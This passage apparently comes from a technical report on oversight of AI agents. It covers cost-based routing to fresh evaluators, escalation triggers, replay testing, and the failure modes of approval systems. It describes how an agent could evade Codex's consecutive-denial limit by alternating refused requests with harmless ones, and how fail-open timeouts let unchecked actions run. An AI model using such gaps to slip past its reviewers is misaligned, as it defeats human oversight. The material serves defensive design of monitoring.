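For Qwen, neither stating the costs nor allowing reasoning helped much by itself. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. The two changes worked much better together, probably because the model needed both the costs and the chance to reason about them. Even with both, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one in eight decisions. The reasoning tests also used only 50 cases per condition.

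Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the statistic, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. For example, if the accuracy is 91% and an error costs ten times as much as escalating, the result is 9% × 10 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the model should act. The trained model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, including film preferences, which were not in its training data.

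But when the researchers removed the statistic, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, typically between 75% and 85%. When an error was four times as bad as escalating, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The training had taught the model to apply the rule, which a program can do without training, but not to judge how likely it was to be right, which is harder. A system should therefore take *p* from measured error rates for the relevant kind of decision and context, and have a program compare it with the threshold.

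### Choosing among three routes

The same reasoning extends to continuing, refreshing and using a fresh evaluator. For each route,

expected cost = route cost + error rate × *L*,

where *L* is the loss from one error. All the inputs in the following example are invented:

| Route | Route cost | Error rate | Total at *L* = $10 | Total at *L* = $50 | Total at *L* = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0 | 8% | **$0.80** | $4.00 | $40.00 |
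| Refresh | $0.40 | 5% | $0.90 | **$2.90** | $25.40 |
| Fresh evaluator | $2 | 3% | $2.30 | $3.50 | **$17.00** |

To find where the best route changes, we set the costs of two routes equal:

- **Continue and refresh:** 0.08*L* = 0.40 + 0.05*L*, so *L* = 0.40 / 0.03, or about $13.
- **Refresh and fresh evaluator:** 0.40 + 0.05*L* = 2 + 0.03*L*, so *L* = 1.60 / 0.02 = $80.

The system should continue when an error would cost less than about $13, refresh its context between $13 and $80, and use a fresh evaluator above $80. A team only needs to know which of these ranges the loss falls in.

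These limits are sensitive to the inputs. If the fresh review costs $0.20, as it did with the short packet, it is better than a refresh at every level of loss and better than continuing when the loss is above $4. In that case, refreshing makes little sense for a single decision.

A refresh can still be worthwhile because it also improves later decisions. If one $0.40 refresh covers ten decisions, it costs $0.04 per decision. With a fresh review at $2, refreshing is then the best route for decisions with about $1.30 to $98 at stake. This assumes that the context stays sound for all ten.

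The fresh evaluator also has to be more accurate than the refreshed one. If a poor packet raises its error rate from 3% to 5%, it is no more accurate and costs more, so it is never the right choice.

### When a trigger is worth having

The comparison so far assumes that the system has detected that the context is bad. In practice it needs a trigger, which costs something to run and is sometimes wrong. Without a trigger, the system can only use a fresh evaluator every time or never.

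This example, again with invented inputs, covers 1,000 decisions. In 200 of them, the context is bad and the continuing evaluator has an error rate of 8%. In the other 800, the context is sound and the continuing evaluator has an error rate of 3%, the same as the fresh evaluator's. A fresh review costs $2. The trigger costs $0.10 per decision, catches 70% of the bad contexts and raises a false alarm in 10% of the sound ones.

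**Never using a fresh evaluator** leads to 200 × 8% + 800 × 3% = 16 + 24 = 40 errors, for a total cost of 40*L*.

**Using a trigger** works out as follows:

1. The trigger runs 1,000 times and costs $100.
2. It fires on 140 bad contexts and 80 sound ones, so the system pays for 220 fresh reviews, which cost $440.
3. The fresh evaluator makes 220 × 3% = 6.6 errors.
4. The trigger misses 60 bad contexts, where the continuing evaluator makes 60 × 8% = 4.8 errors.
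5. The other 720 sound contexts lead to 720 × 3% = 21.6 errors.

That makes 33 errors in all, and the total cost is $540 + 33*L*.

**Always using a fresh evaluator** costs $2,000 for the reviews and leads to 1,000 × 3% = 30 errors, for a total of $2,000 + 30*L*.

| Policy | Errors | Total at *L* = $100 | Total at *L* = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Triggered | 33 | **$3,840** | $17,040 |
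| Always | 30 | $5,000 | **$17,000** |

The trigger prevents seven errors for $540, or about $77 each. Reviewing every decision prevents three more for another $1,460, or about $487 each. The trigger is therefore the best policy when an error costs between $77 and $487. Checking costs more than it saves when an error costs less than $77, and every decision should get a fresh review when an error costs more than $487.

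The size of this middle range depends on the inputs. Each row below changes one assumption:

| Change | Trigger is best between |
|---|---|
| None | $77 and $487 |
| A fresh review costs $20 | $643 and $5,167 |
| A fresh review costs $0.20 | No range |
| The continuing evaluator's error rate in sound contexts is 5% | $63 and $84 |

A trigger is most useful when the fresh review is expensive, such as one by a person or a full code review. If a review costs $0.20, the system should continue without one when an error would cost less than $20 and review every decision when an error would cost more. At that price, a trigger might still be worthwhile to avoid delay, but not to save money.

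The last row represents an agent judging its own actions, which it may do too leniently even when its context is sound. A trigger designed to detect bad contexts misses those errors, so reviewing everything becomes the best policy at a much lower loss. This supports sending an agent's own high-stakes proposals to a fresh evaluator by default, whether or not a trigger fires.

### Adding false refusals

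The examples so far count only the losses from approving bad actions. If a share *b* of proposed actions is bad, a fuller formula is

expected cost = *c* + *b* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *b*) × *r* × *F*,

where *c* is the route cost, *m* the miss rate, *r* the false refusal rate and *F* the cost of one false refusal. The error rates in the examples correspond to *b* × *m*, the share of all decisions in which the evaluator approves a bad action.

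Suppose that the fresh evaluator wrongly refuses good actions in an extra 2% of the decisions it reviews, and that each false refusal costs $25 because a person has to sort it out. This adds 2% × $25 = $0.50 to every fresh review:

| Policy | Extra false refusals | Total at *L* = $100 | Total at *L* = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Triggered | 4.4 | **$3,950** | **$17,150** |
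| Always | 20 | $5,500 | $17,500 |

The trigger is now the best policy at $500 too, and the range where it is best moves up to between $93 and $617. In the comparison of three routes, the loss at which a fresh evaluator becomes worthwhile rises from $80 to $105. If a false refusal costs only a $0.10 retry, it adds a fifth of a cent to each review and changes almost nothing. Giving the agent a clear reason for the refusal and a chance to try again can therefore make frequent fresh review much cheaper.

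False refusals matter more when bad actions are rare. The 8% and 3% error rates could come from a job in which 20% of proposed actions are bad and the two evaluators miss 40% and 15% of them. If only 1% of actions are bad and the miss rates stay the same, the fresh evaluator prevents one error in every 400 decisions. A $2 review is then worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $800. That threshold rises to nearly $1,000 if the fresh evaluator also wrongly refuses an extra 2% of good actions, at a cost of $25 each.

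The cost of review is a strong reason to use fixed rules to select the high-stakes states first. Reviewing every file search would cost a great deal and prevent very little harm, while reviewing a bulk deletion or a change to a production database is much more likely to justify the cost.

Expected cost is also a poor guide when a single loss would be disastrous. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000, but a small company might survive only the $10,000 loss. When an action risks a disastrous loss, the team should keep to the miss-rate limit it set when qualifying the evaluator, even if another route has a lower expected cost.

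## Checking that the whole policy works

A team can test its evaluator, trigger and refresh procedure separately and still have a policy that leads to bad decisions. For example, the trigger might not fire in the contexts where a fresh evaluator would have helped. The team therefore has to test the parts together on its own past decisions, then keep checking them in use.

### Replaying real decisions

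In a paired replay, the continuing, refreshed and fresh evaluators all judge the same saved decisions:

1. **Save the decision point.** The program stores the context, the exact action, the relevant records, and the versions and settings of every model and prompt. *DNative-Twin* (2026) also includes a cutoff time, so that a replay can't use later information.
2. **Draw a sample.** It should include decisions that the policy never escalated.
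3. **Establish the right answer.** Sometimes the outcome settles it, as when a user had to restore deleted files. Otherwise, experts label the action from the records without seeing any evaluator's verdict. Blocked actions always need a label because they have no outcome.
4. **Run all three evaluators.** One gets the saved context, one a context rebuilt from the records as they stood at the time, and one a handoff packet. Tools return recorded results, so nothing real happens.
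5. **Repeat each run several times.**
6. **Run the trigger on each saved context.** The policy's verdict is the one from the route that the trigger and the stakes would have selected.

The last step tests the whole policy without any more evaluator calls. It also allows a comparison with simpler policies, such as always continuing.

In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a similar replay to test whether the context caused a failure. They keep everything before the decision fixed, edit only the context, and compare several answers from each version. Rerunning the whole task would take more computation and be harder to interpret, because later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons. After one round of changes based partly on such replays, scores on three sets of long tasks rose by 3.1 to 4.4 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but changed by between −1.8 and +1.1 points with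 GPT-5.6 Luna. A repair therefore needs its own test, even when a replay has identified a plausible cause.

The comparison is fair only if every evaluator faces the same case. Jarmak found that one planned experiment had given one system a modified code repository and the other the original, under the same task name. The equivalent mistake here would be to show the refreshed evaluator today's mailbox and the continuing evaluator last month's.

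Repeated runs matter because a single run can mislead. In one of Jarmak's comparisons, a configuration led by 0.054 after one run, mostly because of a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035, which could have been chance.

A replay can't show what would have happened after a different verdict, because an agent whose plan was refused might have found a safer plan or a worse one. A team can measure this by randomly assigning whole tasks to the new policy or the old one, starting with tasks where errors are easy to undo.

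### How many decisions to replay

Suppose the continuing evaluator is wrong on 8% of decisions and the fresh evaluator on 3%. In an unpaired test, each evaluator judges a different set of cases, and the number needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. Setting *z*_α to 1.96 gives a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Setting *z*_β to 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large if it exists. Then

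*n* = 2.8² × (0.0736 + 0.0291) / 0.05² ≈ 322,

or about 320 cases per group and 640 in all. Smaller differences take far more. Telling 4% from 3% would need about 5,300 cases per group.

A paired test gives each case to both evaluators. It needs about 330 cases in total if the evaluators' errors are independent, and about 220 if two thirds of the fresh evaluator's errors fall on cases the continuing evaluator also gets wrong. Correlated errors make a second evaluator less useful as a safeguard, but they make this comparison more precise because shared errors cancel out.

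For verdicts that are simply right or wrong, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where exactly one evaluator is wrong. Suppose that in 400 decisions the continuing evaluator makes 32 errors and the fresh one makes 12, including 8 on the same cases. That leaves 24 cases that favour the fresh evaluator and 4 that favour the continuing one:

(24 − 4)² / (24 + 4) = 14.3.

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this difference is very unlikely to be chance.

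Decisions from the same session share context and aren't independent, so a team should take only a few from each session. If 8% and 3% are miss rates, all 320 cases per group also have to be bad actions. If one decision in a hundred is a bad action, finding that many would take about 32,000 randomly chosen decisions per group, so this test needs planted cases too.

Jarmak advises choosing, before the test, the smallest difference that would change the decision. If the budget is too small for the test to detect that difference, the result is "no verdict", which doesn't mean the routes are equally good.

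### Sampling decisions that were not escalated

Escalated decisions are the easiest to study because they already have a second verdict. But they don't show how often the trigger missed a decision that should have been escalated, and most errors may be among the decisions that weren't escalated.

Suppose a policy makes 10,000 decisions and escalates 600. Experts check 300 decisions from each group:

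| Group | Errors in 300 checked | Error rate | Estimated errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 escalated | 9 | 3% | 18 |
| 9,400 not escalated | 3 | 1% | 94 |

The decisions that were not escalated have a lower error rate but about five times as many errors. The estimate of 94 errors is rough because the sample contained only three, and the true number could be from about 30 to 270. The team can narrow that range by checking more of these decisions, especially high-stakes ones, and weighting each type by its share of real work.

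For the same reason, examining only refusals isn't enough. Any misses are among the reviewer's approvals, and OpenAI reports that Codex's reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. A sample should include approved actions and some of the actions that run in the sandbox without review.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Severe errors carried out | Seriously harmful wrong actions that took effect, per 1,000 tasks |
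| Misses | Share of bad actions that the policy approved |
| False refusals | Share of good actions that the policy rejected |
| Trigger detection | Share of unreliable contexts in which the trigger fired |
| Trigger false alarms | Share of sound contexts in which the trigger fired |
| Rerouting | Share of decisions that went to a refresh, a fresh evaluator or a person, counted separately |
| Delay | Median wait, 99th percentile and longest wait |

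An error is carried out at the commit, the moment when a change takes effect. In an example from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an agent commits when it calls the cancellation tool and the database records the reservation as cancelled. Severe errors that are carried out need a separate count from the evaluator's misses, because another safeguard may stop an action that the evaluator wrongly approved. That count also includes harmful actions that skipped review, which are not evaluator misses.

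The replay helps to measure the trigger, because it shows in which saved contexts the evaluator did worse than in a clean one.

Measuring delay takes several figures because an average can hide a long wait. A policy might add two seconds to most decisions and still leave one job waiting all night for a person to respond.

Some measures don't need expert labels, so a team can track them continuously. OpenAI monitors Auto-review's escalation, approval and rejection rates, the delay it adds, and how often users override it. A team should also track how many tasks the agent completes, because a policy can avoid every miss by refusing everything.

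### Failures in operation

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many escalations | Reviews almost never change the verdict | Allow more harmless actions by fixed rule, and make the trigger more selective |
| A failed review counts as approval | Actions run without a recorded verdict | Block the action unless an explicit approval arrives |
| The agent keeps asking after a refusal | Several requests would have the same effect, and one eventually passes | Limit attempts by effect, whatever the wording |
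| The state changes after the verdict | The action affects something the evaluator didn't review | Tie the approval to one exact action and state |
| Endless refreshing | The context is rebuilt repeatedly without a decision | Allow one refresh per decision, then change route |

#### Too many escalations

Excessive escalation adds cost and delay, and it brings back approval fatigue if people handle the reviews. OpenAI recommends fixing the sandbox first, for example by giving the agent access to a neighbouring folder it needs or allowing a narrow command such as `cargo test`. If the replay shows that every evaluator is right about nearly all actions of one type, and an error would do little harm, those actions can stop going to review.

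#### Timeouts that become approvals

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. It compared the checks each place needed with the checks in its code. In 30 of the systems, the code sometimes replaced an invalid reply with a default or passed it on as a normal result.

Such a default can be an approval, as it was in an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The check asks a model whether to allow an action, deny it or ask the user. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the action. Two later safeguards would block the action after an error, but the error never reaches them because the check has already turned it into an approval.

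Weng and colleagues judged 23 of the 146 gaps of this kind to be exploitable, but closing the gap would have hindered the attack in only one of those 23. A timeout can happen without an attacker, though, and may be most likely when the system is busy.

Several systems do the opposite. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens prompts to coding agents for sensitive data, blocks the prompt if the classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns unreadable output or can't be reached. *Right to History* (2026) treats a person's failure to reply in time as a rejection. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code denies an action if the server that reviews it returns no verdict.

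To test how the policy handles evaluator failures, a team can make the evaluator time out, return an empty reply and return nonsense, and check that the action under review does not run in any of these cases.

#### Repeated requests after a refusal

An agent that keeps asking may eventually get a wrong approval. If an evaluator approves a bad action 10% of the time and each review is independent, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. Real reviews are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its verdict, but rewording the request gives the evaluator new chances to err.

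Codex limits both consecutive and total denials, but any other result resets the consecutive count. An agent could therefore alternate refused requests with harmless ones and face only the looser limit on total denials. A program can prevent this by counting together all attempts at the same effect, such as deleting a particular database. If neither the request nor the evidence has changed, the program should return the stored refusal without a new review.

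A reasonable starting limit for a high-stakes action is one refresh, one repeat after a technical failure and one revised proposal after a refusal. After that, the action stays blocked until a person decides. The program has to store these counts outside the agent's context, because a compaction or restart would otherwise reset them.

#### A state that changes after the verdict

A verdict can be right when the evaluator gives it but wrong by the time the action runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 agent tasks, such as handling email and calendars, and found a possible problem of this kind in 56.

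Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly approvals expire in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. They kept each proposed action fixed and checked it against the system's state at the time of the verdict and again eight steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that were right at first were wrong by the second check.

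Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime based on how close the system is to a limit and how fast it has been moving:

lifetime = distance to the limit / recent change per step.

Suppose a network is allowed to lose up to 10% of its data packets. If it is losing 4% and that figure has been moving by one point per step, an approval lasts six steps. If the action would take eight steps to arrive, the system uses a safe fallback instead. This rule reduced expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, it did not lower average performance. A stricter rule that considered only the distance to the limit also eliminated expired approvals there, but it made performance worse.

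The approvals in that test came from a program that knew the right answer at the time, so the result measures only the effect of delay, not an evaluator's own errors. The method also needs a number that changes fairly smoothly. A user can withdraw permission in a single message, so for approvals that depend on permission, the program should check the current state just before acting.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe a system called EffectMatch that also checks what the action does. In their example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Three things could then go wrong:

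- The company blocks the vendor after approving the change.
- The database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved.
- A payment request goes through but the reply gets lost, so the agent pays again.

EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state, the current plan and one execution. It uses up the approval before the action starts, so a crash can't make the approval available again. Where the database allows, it runs the update reversibly, compares the changes with the approved ones, and makes them permanent only if they match exactly. If it can't establish what happened, as with the lost reply, it stops dependent work and doesn't retry automatically.

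In tests on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct execution through and stopped every incorrect change, though the researchers chose which incorrect changes to test. A payment to an outside company can't be held open for inspection, so the program has to check with the payment service whether the first request succeeded before it tries again.

An approval to bulk-delete emails could record the command, the ID of every message, the user's latest instruction, an expiry time and that it can be used only once. It should include only facts that matter to the decision, so that a newsletter that arrives later doesn't cancel approval to delete 200 older messages. *Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling what agents may do, has a similar single-use permit that must match the exact operation and its arguments.

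#### Endless refreshing

A refresh can set off the same trigger again if the rebuilt context is already near the length limit, or if a probe checks for an approval that no record contains. The state may also change faster than the evaluator can review it, so every approval expires.

Each cause needs a different fix. A rebuilt context should start well below the limit, for example at half. If a fact is missing from the records, another refresh won't find it, so the program should ask a person. If the state keeps changing, the program can briefly block other changes to the affected items, or narrow the action to a fixed list.

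### Telling a changed agent from a changed evaluator

When an agent's error rate rises in use, the agent may have got worse, or its scorers may have become stricter. Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied this in *Reliability of AI Agents* using Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, three human reviewers scored 2,611 real interviews in 14 batches, using a checklist that covered nine areas, such as delays, audio quality and conversation structure.

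One reviewer, A, scored interviews in every batch. A second, B, joined in late May and then scored about half of each batch, while a third scored part of one batch. Because A and B worked on the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' strictness from changes in the agent. Their model treats each score as a sum:

score = agent's reliability in that batch + reviewer's strictness or leniency + random variation.

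Reviewer B scored interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A. An interview's batch explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

B's arrival hid the agent's improvement. From early May to August, reliability rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but B's arrival lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole study, the raw trend was almost flat, while the adjusted measure rose by 0.53. A's scores alone also improved, which is good evidence that the adjustment didn't create the improvement. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues.

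A single correction for strictness would not have been enough. B was much harsher than A on delays and about the same on video freezes, yet it reported critical failures in fewer interviews (2.0% against 5.0%). The rate of critical failures also changed differently from the overall score, rising from 2.8% to 6.3% by early May and then falling to 2.5%. A team that watched only the overall score would have missed the rise, so misses and false refusals need to be corrected for and tracked separately.

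Zhang and Esposito point out that a new version of an AI judge is effectively a new reviewer. To separate its effect, a team can have the old and new versions score some of the same cases:

| What changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on saved cases with known answers | The evaluator |
| Results on new work, with stable verdicts on the saved cases | The agent or the kind of work it receives |
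| Both | Possibly both, so compare the old and new evaluators on the new work too |

The study couldn't fully separate changes in the agent from changes in its work. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% in the spring, and applicants later came through different channels. A team should therefore record the type and difficulty of the work with each verdict.

The checklist also missed a problem in a test version of the agent. Reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist scores barely moved. An expert who labels an agent's decisions should likewise be able to report problems the form doesn't cover.

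### A retesting schedule

The agent's reliability also changed when the company had released nothing. The largest jump came around June 1, seven weeks after the last release. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the cause was an unrecorded change, an unannounced update by the model's provider or a different mix of interviews.

They used such movements to estimate how long a test result stays useful. If *P* is the uncertainty (variance) right after a test, *q* is the variance added each week and *D* is the size of change that matters, the result lasts

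weeks = (*D*² − *P*) / *q*.

For *D*, they used the largest change around a release, 0.20 standard deviations. The weekly movement had a standard deviation of 0.086, so *q* is about 0.0074, and their figures imply that *P* was about 0.003. This gives (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks. After that, the company could no longer tell whether a change of 0.20 standard deviations had happened.

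The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the movement came in a few jumps, so reliability might stay the same for months and then change overnight. The study also concerns one interviewing agent and its human reviewers, not approvals of dangerous actions. Five weeks is therefore a starting point for the longest gap between full tests, and high-stakes decisions need more frequent checks:

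| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before changing a model, prompt, handoff packet, trigger or tool | Run the paired replay and the tests for timeouts and changed states |
| Every week | Run the evaluator on known cases, and label a small sample of new decisions from every route |
| At least every five weeks | Repeat the full replay with recent decisions, even if nothing is known to have changed |
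| After a severe error or an unexplained jump | Retest immediately, and send the affected decisions to another qualified evaluator or a person until the cause is clear |

Replaying past cases before a model upgrade can also show where the two versions differ. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a tool that gives a new model the tool results recorded in past cases, then compares its observations, inferences and final verdicts with the old model's.

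After a few months, the team can estimate its own rate of change and adjust the schedule. In Zhang and Esposito's model, the best interval is roughly proportional to the square root of a test's cost divided by the product of the rate of change and the harm from being wrong. The interval should therefore double if a test becomes four times as expensive, and halve if the harm becomes four times as great.
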